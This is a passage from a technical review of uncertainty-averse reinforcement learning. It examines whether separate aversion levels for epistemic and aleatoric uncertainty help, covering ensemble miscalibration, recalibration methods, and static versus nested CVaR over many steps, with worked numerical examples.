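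Their experiments give little sign of a benefit. In a small grid world, averaged over about 100 runs, the averse agent behaved almost exactly like the neutral one, apart from a minor difference in the number of falls. An agent that sought epistemic risk explored too much and did worse.

In an option-pricing task, the agent with β = −0.001 was too cautious, as was one that maximised the CVaR of the models' average rewards. Agents with β = −0.01 and −0.1 behaved much like an ordinary risk-neutral learner. The formula implies the opposite, since a β closer to zero should mean less caution. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis do not explain the reversal, but they say that their learning algorithm needs lower variance, so the differences may not reflect β.

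### Options that look better than they are

Another common argument for extra aversion to ignorance is that optimisation tends to select overestimated options. Suppose that ten options have true values drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that each estimate adds an independent error with the same distribution. The highest estimate is 2.18 on average, but the true value of that option averages only half as much, 1.09.

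A Bayesian with the correct prior would not be disappointed. Bayes' rule halves every estimate in this example, because half of the variation between estimates is error. The best option then has an expected value of 1.09, which is what it delivers on average. If some estimates had larger errors, Bayes' rule would shrink those more. This extra shrinkage would come from the Bayesian's beliefs and require no aversion to uncertainty, although it would look like a penalty for ignorance.

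Unlike the argument from shared errors, this one does not justify a separate preference about ignorance when the belief is right. It applies when the estimates have not been shrunk enough, which can easily happen with neural networks trained on a limited log. Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain Ellsberg's choices in a similar way, as a habit people acquire from dealing with opponents who may know more or can influence the odds. An optimiser creates a similar hazard because it disproportionately selects options with errors in their favour. The right size for such a penalty depends on how large the errors are, not on how much the designer dislikes ignorance.

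## Whether separate levels guard against miscalibrated uncertainty estimates

Rigter and colleagues also suggested that composite measures might help if the uncertainty estimates are badly calibrated. An estimate is calibrated when it matches the size of the actual errors. If a model predicts a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, about 68 per cent of outcomes should fall within 2 of the predicted mean and about 95 per cent within 4. By this argument, a designer who is equally averse to epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty could still want separate aversion levels, to compensate for errors in each estimate.

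The argument has four premises:

1. The estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are miscalibrated.
2. They are wrong by different amounts. If both standard deviations were half their true size, a pooled measure with twice the penalty factor would correct them in the normal case.
3. A separate level for each kind of uncertainty can offset the error in its estimate.
4. The designer can find the right levels.

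For an offline learner, the fourth premise depends on how well logged data can predict a policy's performance, which is a separate problem. The other three can be tested on their own.

### Ensembles understate their errors

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested a published ensemble of five networks that predicts the movements of a four-legged robot. The ensemble is part of a method that trains a policy inside the learned model and subtracts the networks' disagreement from the reward. Over predictions of up to 100 steps, disagreement ranked the errors very well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but it was far too small. One step ahead, the average error was 8.3 times the disagreement, and only 16 per cent of outcomes fell within one standard deviation. To raise that share to 68 per cent, Singh had to multiply the disagreement by 6.6 at one step, by 31 over 100 steps and by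 42 over 368.

This is partly due to the ensemble's design. The five networks share most of their parameters, so their predictions can differ only over what the shared part represents. The program also feeds the average prediction back to all of them at every step, so the differences do not build up as the errors do. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, the share of outcomes within one standard deviation over 100 steps rose from 4.6 to 33 per cent. Five fully separate networks still understated their squared error one step ahead by a factor of 2.6, compared with 7.6 for a shared ensemble.

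These figures come from one robot and a small dataset, and Singh trained no policy. The errors include any real randomness in the robot's movements, which disagreement is not meant to measure, so the underestimate of epistemic uncertainty alone may be somewhat smaller.

Estimates of epistemic uncertainty are also likely to be too low for more general reasons. In *Position: Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) point out that the members of a standard ensemble learn from the same data and differ only in their random starting weights and the order of training. Their disagreement therefore leaves out how much the predictions would change with a different sample of data. To measure this, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 datasets from a known process and trained ten networks on each. The predictions varied more than a standard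 ensemble's disagreement indicated. Other common methods also fell short, and they advise treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds.

Disagreement among ensemble members also misses any error they all share. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz et al., 2026) splits the expected squared error of a prediction, excluding noise, into the variance of the functions that remain plausible given the data and the squared distance between the prediction and the average of those functions. An ensemble can at best estimate the variance. If its members are all too simple to fit the data, they can agree closely on a prediction that is far from the average of the plausible functions.

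*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) is more favourable, stating that errors outside the logged data typically correlate highly with epistemic estimates. This is compatible with Singh's results, because estimates can correlate highly with errors and still have the wrong scale. A correct ranking is enough to decide which predictions to check first, but a risk measure also needs the right scale because it determines how much average reward to give up to avoid a given amount of uncertainty.

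### Whether the two estimates are wrong by different amounts

Researchers rarely know the true amount of each uncertainty, so they have often judged estimates indirectly, for example by whether epistemic uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs. Wizgall and colleagues instead kept the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated new outcomes from known random functions with known noise. They could then compute the true value of each uncertainty and compare it with the estimates of 17 methods. The rank correlation between estimated and true values ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. By this measure, epistemic uncertainty was harder to estimate.

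How well epistemic and aleatoric estimates separate depends on the method and the task. A common worry is that they measure the same thing. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) describes an ensemble of image classifiers whose two estimates were almost perfectly correlated. It also cites evidence that aleatoric estimates detect unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic ones do. Some correlation is correct, however, because the true uncertainties can rise and fall together. In Wizgall and colleagues' benchmark, the average correlation between the true noise and the variance of the plausible functions was 0.42, compared with 0.36 between the two estimates of a standard neural ensemble. Another method's two estimates were perfectly correlated.

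These correlations concern order and not size. For size, Jiménez and colleagues give a clear example in which the two estimates err in opposite directions. They trained an ensemble on a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, where there is almost no noise, and is smooth on the right, where there is a lot. The networks failed to follow the oscillations. Each network also estimates the noise from the errors it makes, so its estimate is roughly

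true noise variance + squared systematic error.

On the left, the ensemble therefore reported far too much aleatoric uncertainty. Its epistemic estimate stayed low because the members made the same mistake.

In Singh's case, the noise estimate was too small instead. The training program drew a random value from each predicted normal distribution and penalised its squared distance from the actual outcome. For a predicted mean μ, standard deviation σ and outcome y, the average penalty is (μ − y)² + σ², which is lowest when σ is zero, however noisy the data are. On artificial data with known noise, this procedure gave an estimate 22 times too small, while ordinary maximum-likelihood training gave an estimate 0.98 times the true value.

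The two estimates can therefore be wrong by different amounts, as the argument requires. But the aleatoric estimate can be too high or too low, depending on the model and the training program, so a designer cannot know in advance whether the inner level should be stricter or milder than usual.

### Noise estimates where there is no noise

The problem is easy to see in the standard D4RL robot simulations. They are deterministic, so the true aleatoric uncertainty about the next state is zero. Yet each network in 1R2R predicts a normal distribution with some width. This design follows *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018), which used the width to represent aleatoric uncertainty. In a deterministic environment, any width must come from what the network has failed to learn.

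Some offline methods measure uncertainty about the model by the standard deviation that a network predicts, which other work treats as aleatoric uncertainty. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the largest standard deviation that any network predicts, and attributes the practice to earlier methods such as MOPO, which subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the reward.

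Estimates of future reward have a similar problem. Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, notes that while an agent is learning, its policy keeps changing and exploiting small errors in its value estimates. The targets for those estimates therefore vary even in a deterministic environment. Özalp calls this variation aleatoric, trains one network to predict it and penalises it, which helps to prevent overestimation. But the variation would disappear if the agent knew the true values, so it is epistemic by the definition used here.

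A designer who sets the inner level to 1 because the environment is deterministic would discard the information in the predicted width. But that width does not fully replace an ensemble. On one D4RL dataset for the hopping robot, Rigter and colleagues' algorithm scored 81.6 with its ensemble and 45.8 with a single network, although results varied widely between runs.

### Where a separate level works

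The two actions that pooling could not tell apart, with σ_A = 4 and σ_E = 1 for one and the values swapped for the other, show how the correction is supposed to work. Suppose that the ensemble reports only half of the true σ_E for each, so 0.5 and 2. The scores become:

| Rule | σ_E used | Noisy, well understood | Predictable, poorly understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled CVaR, α = 0.1 | True | 2.76 | 2.76 |
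| Pooled CVaR, α = 0.1 | Halved | 2.93 | 6.08 |
| Composite, α_A = 0.5, α_E = 0.1 | True | 5.05 | 2.18 |
| Composite, α_A = 0.5, α_E = 0.1 | Halved | 5.93 | 5.69 |
| Composite, α_A = 0.5, k(α_E) doubled | Halved | 5.05 | 2.18 |

Pooled CVaR now ranks the poorly understood action well above the other. No level below 1 corrects this ranking, because the reported total standard deviations are 4.03 and 2.24.

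With its original levels, the composite measure still prefers the well-understood action, but by a small margin. Doubling k(α_E) from 1.755 to 3.51 restores both scores exactly, because 3.51 times half of σ_E equals 1.755 times σ_E. More generally, if the reported σ_E is too small by a factor c, multiplying k(α_E) by c corrects every score in the normal case and leaves the inner penalty unchanged.

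*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) provides some practical support. It tested different weights on the epistemic penalty when training policies for a four-legged robot inside a learned model. Larger weights narrowed the gap between the reward the model predicted and the reward in the simulator. Without a penalty, the policy visited more uncertain states and the model predicted a higher reward. Larger weights also lowered the predicted reward, so a narrower gap is not by itself evidence of a better policy.

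### Corrections that a small ensemble cannot express

A penalty factor of 3.51 requires an outer level of about 0.0006, which is far smaller than a five-member ensemble can represent. An ensemble would need well over 2,000 members for its worst member to give an average penalty of 3.51 standard deviations.

Compensating for larger errors requires absurdly small levels. If the disagreement were too small by Singh's one-step factor of 6.6, a designer would have to set the outer level to about 0.0000002 to get the caution that 0.5 was meant to provide, and to around 10⁻³⁰ to get the caution of 0.1.

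Fitting a normal distribution to the members' scores would allow any penalty factor. But once the aversion level also has to compensate for a faulty ensemble, it no longer describes the designer's attitude to epistemic uncertainty, and retraining the ensemble may change the right value.

### Errors that vary from state to state

A single outer level multiplies the epistemic penalty by the same factor everywhere, but the error in the estimate may differ between states. Suppose the example had a third action, also with mean 10 and σ_A = 1, that lies far outside the data. Its true σ_E is 4, but the models' predictions happen to be close together there, so the estimated σ_E is only 0.2. Its correct composite score is 2.18, but after the correction that worked for the other two actions, it scores 8.50 and ranks first.

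Making the outer level stricter cannot solve this. The third action has the smallest reported σ_E, so raising the penalty factor lowers its score by less than the others' and extends its lead.

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, observed this kind of failure in a simulated robot task. They trained three networks to predict what happens when the robot pushes a block, using features that a fixed image-recognition network extracts from camera images. Under familiar conditions, the networks' disagreement ranked one-step prediction errors fairly well. When the floor was made slippery, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its usual level, but disagreement fell to 0.77 times its own. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the block's movement, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

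Further tests suggested why. All three networks used the robot's own velocity and the block's position but ignored how the block had responded to earlier pushes, which would have revealed a slippery floor. Khan and Šiljak therefore do not expect a more diverse ensemble to fix the problem, and a stricter penalty on disagreement would not fix it either.

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in models that predict many steps ahead in a learned representation of images. The models' simulated runs drifted towards situations common in the training data, where disagreement shrank even as the gap between the simulated run and the real environment grew. The method used in Singh's robot model has a milder version of the problem, since the correction factor it needed rose from 6.6 to 42 as predictions got longer. A designer could use a different factor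 for each prediction length, but would then have to choose many settings instead of one.

### Model error that ends up in the noise estimate

The correction also assumes that each estimate measures only its own kind of uncertainty. The predictable, poorly understood action described earlier has a true aleatoric variance of 1 and a true epistemic variance of 16. If the networks make a systematic error, as in Jiménez and colleagues' example, and 12 units of epistemic variance end up in the aleatoric estimate, the reported variances are 13 aleatoric and 4 epistemic, and the total is still 17.

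| Rule | True variances (1 and 16) | Reported variances (13 and 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled CVaR, α = 0.1 | 2.76 | 2.76 |
| Composite, α_A = 0.5, α_E = 0.1 | 2.18 | 3.61 |
| Composite, α_A = 1, α_E = 0.1 | 2.98 | 6.49 |

The pooled score depends only on the total, so it does not change, but the composite score becomes too lenient because the milder inner level now applies to most of the epistemic uncertainty.

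Each level also stops controlling the type of uncertainty it is meant to control. Moving the inner level from 0.5 to 1 should remove a penalty of 0.80 for chance. With the reported variances it removes 2.88, most of which was a penalty for ignorance. A designer who made this change to be neutral about chance would also become much less cautious about the model.

Miscalibration can therefore favour either kind of measure. If the total uncertainty is wrong because one component is too small, a composite measure can sometimes correct the error, but a pooled measure cannot. If the total is right but is split wrongly between the components, pooling is safer. The second case is plausible wherever the log has plenty of data, because networks trained by maximum likelihood widen their predicted distributions to match their errors.

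### Recalibrating the estimates first

A more direct remedy is to correct the estimates before applying any aversion to them. In the example with the halved σ_E, doubling the reported values makes the two pooled scores equal again and restores the composite scores at the original aversion levels. Those levels then reflect only the designer's attitudes. Correcting the estimates and correcting the outer level both require the designer to know that the estimate is too small by a factor of two.

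Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a general procedure for an agent that can still collect data:

1. Let the agent act and record what happens.
2. Divide all the data collected so far into a training set and a calibration set.
3. Train the model on the training set.
4. For each outcome in the calibration set, find where it falls in the predicted distribution. If 20 per cent of outcomes fall below the predicted 10th percentile, relabel that point as the 20th percentile. Fit a smooth curve that makes such corrections across the whole distribution.
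5. Apply the curve to all new predictions, use them to plan, and return to step 1.

They tested recalibration on several tasks. In one, a program ordered perishable goods for a shop, using sales records for 100 products from an Ecuadorian supermarket chain. Recalibrating its demand forecasts reduced the number of items wasted or out of stock from 20,506 to 16,793, or 18 per cent (the paper's text gives 14 per cent). The original forecasts had led the program to order too little. On a simulated running robot, the recalibrated agent needed half as much experience as the leading method of the time. In another set of tasks, recalibration made no difference when the model's assumptions were correct, but it usually helped on real data, which violated those assumptions.

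Simpler corrections adjust only one number. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) holds out a tenth of the data after each episode and searches for the parameter value that gives the lowest calibration error. *UNIQ* (2026) applies a related idea to offline learning. It observes that the scale of an ensemble's disagreement depends on the task, and normalises the disagreement with conformal prediction, which uses errors on held-out data to set the width of a prediction range.

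Singh tried a separate correction factor for each prediction length on the robot model, fitting the factors on nine recorded episodes and testing them on the tenth. The share of outcomes within one standard deviation was close to 68 per cent at every length. But over 100 steps, only 84 per cent fell within two standard deviations, instead of 95, because large errors were more common than in a normal distribution. This matters for CVaR, which depends on the tail. It is also unclear whether the published model had already trained on these episodes. In a stricter test, with Singh's own models and episodes they had not trained on, only 72 of 180 checks met the calibration target, although the overall average was close to 68 per cent.

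### Correcting two estimates with one set of outcomes

Malik and colleagues recalibrate the whole predictive distribution, as a pooled measure requires. A composite measure requires a separate correction for each component, which is harder because each observed error combines the effects of chance and ignorance. *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes that existing datasets generally do not include the true noise, so researchers often use them to check only the predicted mean and the total uncertainty.

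It is sometimes possible to recover both factors from held-out errors. Suppose that the log contains many situations like each of the first two actions. The average squared error is 17 in both groups. If the reported aleatoric variance needs a factor a and the reported epistemic variance a factor b, the halved estimates give

16a + 0.25b = 17 and a + 4b = 17.

The solution is a = 1 and b = 4. The noise estimate is right, and the epistemic variance is too small by a factor of four, so σ_E has to double. The data determine both factors because the ratio of the two variances differs between the groups. If the two estimates always rose and fell together, as they nearly did for the image classifiers, many pairs of factors would fit equally well.

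The same calculation cannot detect model error that has moved into the noise estimate. With reported variances of 16 and 1 for the noisy action and 13 and 4 for the other, the equations are

16a + b = 17 and 13a + 4b = 17,

and the solution is a = b = 1. The estimates look perfectly calibrated, but the composite measure would still be too lenient towards the second action. To find the mistake, the designer would need repeated outcomes from the same state and action, whose spread would reveal the true noise. A log of continuous measurements rarely contains such repeats.

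*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) instead computes the ratio of aleatoric variance to total variance and treats a state and action as sufficiently certain only if the ratio is high. Under the paper's assumptions, its noise estimate converges to the true noise. But a systematic error that inflates the noise estimate would also raise the ratio, so the method would treat the model as more certain where it was wrong. For the action above, the ratio should be 1/17, or about 0.06, but the reported variances give 13/17, or about 0.76.

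### What held-out data cannot test

In the offline setting, held-out data come from the same log as the training data, so they can only be used to check calibration on the states and actions the log covers. They can show that σ_E is too small by a factor of two there, but not that it is too small by a factor of 20 elsewhere. For example, if a log contains only adult patients, a model can be perfectly calibrated on held-out adults and still be badly wrong about children.

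Optimising a policy makes this gap matter more because the search for high predicted reward can find the model's blind spots, as the tutorial *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. The policy may visit these often even if they are rare. The held-out errors, by contrast, average over the states the logging policy visited.

Malik and colleagues' agent avoids much of this problem because it collects new data with its current policy in every round. If the policy moves into a region where the model is overconfident, the next calibration set includes outcomes from that region. An offline learner collects no new data, so it can't correct its calibration this way. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) called obtaining a model with guaranteed calibration an open question, especially when conditions change, and Khan and Šiljak's results show that disagreement can still be very misleading.

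Good performance within the data also does not show which method to trust outside it. Wizgall and colleagues trained their methods on white wines and tested whether epistemic uncertainty rose for red ones. They chose red and white test wines equally far from the training data, so that distance alone could not distinguish them. The two methods that had tracked the true uncertainty best in the main benchmark barely distinguished the wines, scoring 0.53 and 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing. A standard ensemble did best, with only 0.67.

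A designer can make the test harder by holding out a whole region of the data instead of random entries. For example, a hospital with records of patients of all ages could train the model without those over 80, then compare the model's uncertainty with its errors for that group. This tests extrapolation directly, but only to regions where the log has data. A correction that works for patients over 80 may not work for children, or for a dose that no doctor has prescribed.

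A designer could still recalibrate on the held-out data and then set a stricter outer level as a safety margin for whatever those data do not cover. This margin would give some protection where the models disagree, though the designer could not determine its proper size from the log. Where the models agree but are wrong, the designer would need a different safeguard, such as keeping the policy close to the logged actions.

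## What the levels mean over many steps and as data accumulate

A designer can apply the two aversion levels once, to the total reward of an episode, or at every step. The same levels can be mild in one case and extreme in the other.

### Static and dynamic risk

Static risk is the risk of the total reward, measured once from the start of the episode. Dynamic risk is computed backwards from the end. At each step, the risk measure is applied to the immediate reward plus the result already computed for the next state, so the risk measures are nested. The two methods give the same number for plain averages but usually not for CVaR.

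Suppose that a fund loses 10 or breaks even on its first day, with equal probability. If it breaks even, the manager can take a sure gain of 2 on the second day or a gamble that pays 0 or 10 with equal probability. At level 0.75, the scores are:

| Plan after breaking even | Static CVaR at the start | Nested CVaR at the start | CVaR on the second day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure gain | −6.0 | −6.0 | 2.0 |
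| Gamble | −6.7 | −5.6 | 3.3 |

Under static CVaR, the manager plans to take the sure gain but prefers the gamble once the first day has gone well. At the start, the loss of 10 makes up most of the worst three quarters of outcomes, so only the worse half of the gamble counts. On the second day that loss is no longer possible, so some of the gamble's better half also counts.

A criterion is time-consistent if a plan that is best at the start remains best as events unfold. Nested CVaR has this property, and under it the manager prefers the gamble on both days. Ma and colleagues give time consistency as a main reason for nesting. Time consistency allows dynamic programming, which finds the best action for the last step, then for the step before it, and so on. The Bellman equation links the value of one state to the values of the next.

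However, the nested score is harder to interpret. The static score of −6 is the average of the worst three quarters of total outcomes, whereas the nested score of −5.6 has no such simple description.

### How a mild level becomes a severe one

When rewards and beliefs are normally distributed, we can calculate exactly how much stricter nesting is. Suppose an episode has H steps and each reward is normal with the same unknown mean μ and a known standard deviation σ_A. The agent's belief about μ is normal with mean m and standard deviation σ_E, and the agent does not update it during the episode.

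As with repeated runs of a policy, chance partly cancels out over the steps but an error in μ does not. The noise in the total reward has a standard deviation of √H σ_A, whereas the mean of the total has a standard deviation of Hσ_E across the belief. Applying the composite measure once to the total gives

static composite = Hm − k(α_A)√H σ_A − k(α_E)Hσ_E.

If the agent applies the composite measure at every step, each step subtracts the full one-step penalties, and the total is

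stepwise composite = Hm − Hk(α_A)σ_A − Hk(α_E)σ_E.

The epistemic penalty is the same in both formulas because the stepwise measure treats the model as bad at every step, and a single bad model would do harm at every step. The stepwise aleatoric penalty is larger by a factor of √H because the measure also treats luck as somewhat bad at every step, even though good and bad luck tend to cancel out when they are independent across steps.

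At level 0.9, CVaR subtracts 0.195 standard deviations. Over 100 steps the stepwise penalty for chance is 19.5σ_A, while the static penalty is 10k(α_A)σ_A. The two are equal when k(α_A) is 1.95, which corresponds to a static level of about 0.065. The same calculation for other horizons gives:

| Steps | Static inner level equivalent to 0.9 at every step | Stepwise inner level equivalent to a static 0.5 |
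|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.864 |
| 100 | 0.065 | 0.965 |
| 1,000 | about one in a billion | 0.991 |

The outer level needs no such conversion, so the balance between the two levels changes with the length of the episode. For example, the noisy, well-understood action (σ_A = 4, σ_E = 1) and the predictable, poorly understood one (σ_A = 1, σ_E = 4) each have mean 10 and, with both levels at 0.1, a one-step composite score of 1.2. If the agent repeats the same action for 100 steps, the stepwise measure still scores both at 1.2 per step. The static measure gives 7.5 per step for the noisy action and 2.8 for the predictable one.

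How severe a stepwise level becomes also depends on the kind of risk. Suppose an episode of 100 steps has a 0.1 per cent chance of a crash at each step, and a crash gives a loss of 1 and ends the episode. The overall chance of a crash is 9.5 per cent. Stepwise CVaR at 0.9 multiplies the chance at each step by 1/0.9, which brings the total to 10.5 per cent. Static CVaR at about 0.905 would give the same score, so here compounding hardly changes the level.

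In the dual form, stepwise CVaR at level α can multiply the probability of any sequence of outcomes by at most 1/α at each step. This limits the compounding, because over H steps the score is never below that of static CVaR at level α^H. For 100 steps at α = 0.9, that level is about 0.00003. A designer who knows only the stepwise level therefore knows very little about how cautious the policy will be over a whole episode. 1R2R has this problem because it reweights the predicted next states at every step.

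### Redrawing the model at every step

A simulator can also err in the opposite direction. Suppose it picks a random ensemble member at every step, and the designer then measures the risk of the total simulated reward. One member may be too optimistic, but the next is probably less so, and the errors average out as if they were independent. In reality the agent faces one world, so a mistaken belief about it is wrong at every step.

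In the normal case, redrawing μ at each step shrinks the standard deviation of the total's mean from Hσ_E to √H σ_E. For 100 steps with the noisy action, an inner level of 0.5 and an outer level of 0.1, the penalties are:

| Method | Penalty for chance | Penalty for ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Static risk, one model per episode | 32 | 176 |
| Stepwise risk | 319 | 176 |
| Static risk, model redrawn at every step | 32 | 18 |

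The last method understates the penalty for ignorance by a factor of ten. To avoid this, the simulator can run each whole episode with a single ensemble member, compute the inner risk separately for each member, and apply the outer measure at the end.

*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* makes the same distinction and illustrates it with an example. An agent earns 1 for each step it spends in a state, and stays there for another step with an unknown probability X, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each later reward counts half as much as the one before. If X is fixed, the expected return is 1/(1 − X/2), which averages 2 log 2, or 1.386, over the belief. If X is redrawn at every step, the average is 1.333. The standard deviation of the expected return changes more than the average, falling from 0.28 to 0.20.

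The example also shows why fixed models cause trouble for dynamic programming. If the value of the state is 1.386, the Bellman equation should return 1.386 when it adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of staying, but it returns 1 + ½ × ½ × 1.386 = 1.347. An agent that has stayed for one step has learned that X is probably high, so its prospects are better than at the start, and a value that depends only on the state cannot reflect this.

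### Which risk measures allow dynamic programming

The same paper, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, proves how much this problem restricts the choice of risk measure. It considers criteria that take the expected return under each model and apply a risk measure only across models. The risk measure must depend only on the distribution of these expected returns and must never give a better option a lower score. If the true model is fixed but unknown, only the worst case and the best case satisfy the Bellman equation in general. If the model is redrawn at every step, the plain average also satisfies it, but CVaR does not in either setting.

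The proof first shows that a measure compatible with dynamic programming must have two properties. Doubling a reward must double its score, and the score of a sum of independent rewards must equal the sum of their scores. CVaR lacks the second property. For two independent normal rewards, each with standard deviation σ, the CVaR of their sum is √2 k(α)σ below the mean of the sum, while the sum of their CVaRs is 2k(α)σ below it.

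If a measure has both properties, it gives the average of many independent copies of a reward the same score as a single copy. But that average is almost certain to be close to the mean, so a measure that responds smoothly to changes in the distribution must return the mean. The worst and best cases are exceptions because they do not respond smoothly, since an outcome can determine the score if its probability is one in a million but not if it is zero.

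The theorem allows static risk across models, but it rules out finding the best policy with a Bellman equation that uses the ordinary states and the same risk measure at each step. The paper lists three alternatives: adding information to the state, using nested risk, and improving the policy directly by following the gradient of its score.

Wang, Lin and Zhou (2025), in *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions*, take the gradient route. They apply a coherent outer measure to a loss that can depend on how often the policy visits each state and takes each action, and not only on total cost. For an outer CVaR, their method amounts to the following:

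1. Draw a sample of models from the belief.
2. Estimate the policy's loss under each model.
3. Give a weight of 1/α_E to the worst share α_E of the models and a weight of zero to the others.
4. Estimate how a small change in the policy would alter its loss under each model, average these estimates using the weights, and adjust the policy accordingly. Then repeat.

Each model stays fixed for a whole episode, so model errors do not average out. The error bound shrinks with the square root of both the number of updates and the number of samples, so halving it takes about four times as many of each. In general, the method is only guaranteed to approach a policy that small changes no longer improve, which may not be the best one. A strict outer level also wastes most of the sample, since only 5 of 100 models affect each update at a level of 0.05.

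It is less certain that the theory applies to a full composite measure with CVaR at both stages. Wang and colleagues assume that the loss is convex in the visit frequencies, so the loss of a mixture of two policies never exceeds the weighted average of their separate losses. CVaR can violate this assumption. For example, an equal mixture of a sure cost of 1 and a sure cost of 0 has a CVaR of 1 at level 0.5, while the average of their separate CVaRs is 0.5.

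### Making the belief part of the state

Ma and colleagues combine nested risk with extra information in the state. Their agent keeps track of both its physical situation s and its belief b about the unknown parameters. Restated for rewards, their Bellman equation is

V(s, b) = max over actions of ρ_E( ρ_A( r + γV(s′, b′) | M ) ),

where ρ_A and ρ_E are the inner and outer measures, r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state, and b′ is the belief after Bayes' rule has taken account of what happened. The levels can change from step to step, so a designer could make the inner level milder for longer episodes and still use dynamic programming.

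For an endless task with bounded costs, Ma and colleagues prove that the equation has exactly one solution and that a program can find it by repeated substitution. If two guesses at V differ by at most d, substituting each into the right-hand side gives results that differ by at most γd. With γ = 0.8, as in their inventory experiment, ten substitutions reduce any error to at most about 11 per cent of its original size.

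Beliefs are hard to work with in practice because each one is a whole distribution and there are infinitely many of them. Ma and colleagues restrict beliefs to families that a few numbers can describe. For a bet that can only win or lose, two counts are enough. For other problems, their program builds a grid of representative beliefs, merges those that are close together, and assigns each new belief to the nearest one on the grid.

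Learning during the episode does not necessarily make the agent less cautious. In the Gaussian case, a disappointing reward also lowers the agent's forecast for every remaining step, and the nested measure penalises both the low reward and the lower forecast. If the Bayesian update at step t moves the estimated mean by a fraction K of the surprise, the epistemic and aleatoric penalties at that step both grow by a factor of 1 + (H − t)K. For the noisy action, K starts at 1/17, so the factor at the first of 100 steps is 6.8.

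With an inner level of 0.5 and an outer level of 0.1, learning raises the total penalty for chance over the episode from 319 to 724, and the total penalty for ignorance from 176 to 254. The expected total reward is 1,000, so the score drops from 505 to 22. The static composite score is 793. This calculation leaves out the main benefit of learning, which is that the agent can switch to a better action, but it still shows that levels chosen for a single decision can be far too strict in a nested model.

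### The betting and inventory experiments

In the first of their two experiments, Ma and colleagues simulate a gambler with 80 units of money, who can stake up to 10 units in each of eight rounds. The true chance of winning is 0.6, but the gambler knows only the results of N earlier rounds. The outer level is 0.6 and the inner level 0.8. Ma and colleagues repeated each test with 100 different datasets and recorded how the resulting policies performed at the true odds. With losses turned into profits, the main results are:

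| Method | Mean profit, N = 5 | Variance, N = 5 | Mean profit, N = 150 | Variance, N = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single estimate, average outcome | 10.85 | 60.53 | 15.37 | 0.96 |
| Best single estimate, CVaR | 8.29 | 50.07 | 14.36 | 0.88 |
| Belief, neutral at both stages | 12.33 | 16.79 | 15.60 | 0.82 |
| Belief, outer CVaR only | 11.43 | 13.04 | 15.89 | 0.63 |
| Belief, nested CVaR | 9.09 | 12.39 | 15.39 | 0.67 |
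| Worst case over models | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the improvement in stability comes from replacing the single estimate with a belief. With five earlier rounds, this cuts the variance from 60.53 to 16.79 and raises the mean profit, without any risk aversion. Aversion to ignorance then lowers the variance to 13.04 and reduces the profit by 0.9. Adding aversion to chance reduces the profit by another 2.3 and hardly changes the variance, while the worst-case gambler never bets.

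However, the figures do not fit the stated settings. Staking 10 units in all eight rounds would earn 16 on average without commission, but only 13.6 after the paper's 5 per cent commission on winnings. The result for nested CVaR with plenty of data is also puzzling. An inner level of 0.8 raises the probability of losing from 0.4 to 0.5, so a bet of 10 units scores −0.25 with commission and 0 without it. A gambler who was nearly certain of the true odds would therefore have little or no reason to bet, yet the table shows almost the maximum profit for this method.

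Ma and colleagues also tried levels of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.9 at each stage, and found that the inner level had more influence on how cautious the gambler was. They explain that some bets win even under a bad model, whereas strict aversion to chance makes the gambler focus on losing. This is consistent with the arithmetic of a single bet, in which, with commission, any inner level below about 0.82 makes betting unattractive even at the true odds.

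Their method was also faster than the earlier approach of Lin and colleagues, which used a grid of about a million combinations of state and belief. With value at risk as the outer measure and an average as the inner one, their method took 5.5 seconds, compared with 835 seconds for the earlier approach.

In the second experiment, a warehouse orders stock without knowing the average demand. Each unit costs 2 to order, 4 to hold and 6 if a customer wants it when the warehouse has run out. Demand follows a Poisson distribution, and the belief about its mean depends only on the total demand so far and the number of periods. If demand averages 10, the standard deviation of the belief is about 0.9 after 10 periods and 0.3 after 100, while the standard deviation of demand itself stays at 3.2.

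Across 100 repetitions, the gap between the computed value and the value under the true demand distribution shrank towards zero. The gap closed more slowly with CVaR as both the outer and inner measure than with value at risk as the outer measure and an average as the inner one, but it varied less between repetitions. These results confirm that the method converges as intended, but they do not show that a manager gains from having two aversion levels, because the comparison changed the type of outer measure and the inner level at the same time.

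### How caution fades as data accumulate

Ma and colleagues also prove in general that the value of the best policy converges to its value under the true model. The gap typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√t after t observations, or 1/t if small errors in the parameter barely affect the inner risk. As in a one-step decision, only the inner penalty eventually remains. More data don't reduce its compounding over many steps, which would be just as severe for an agent that knew the model perfectly.

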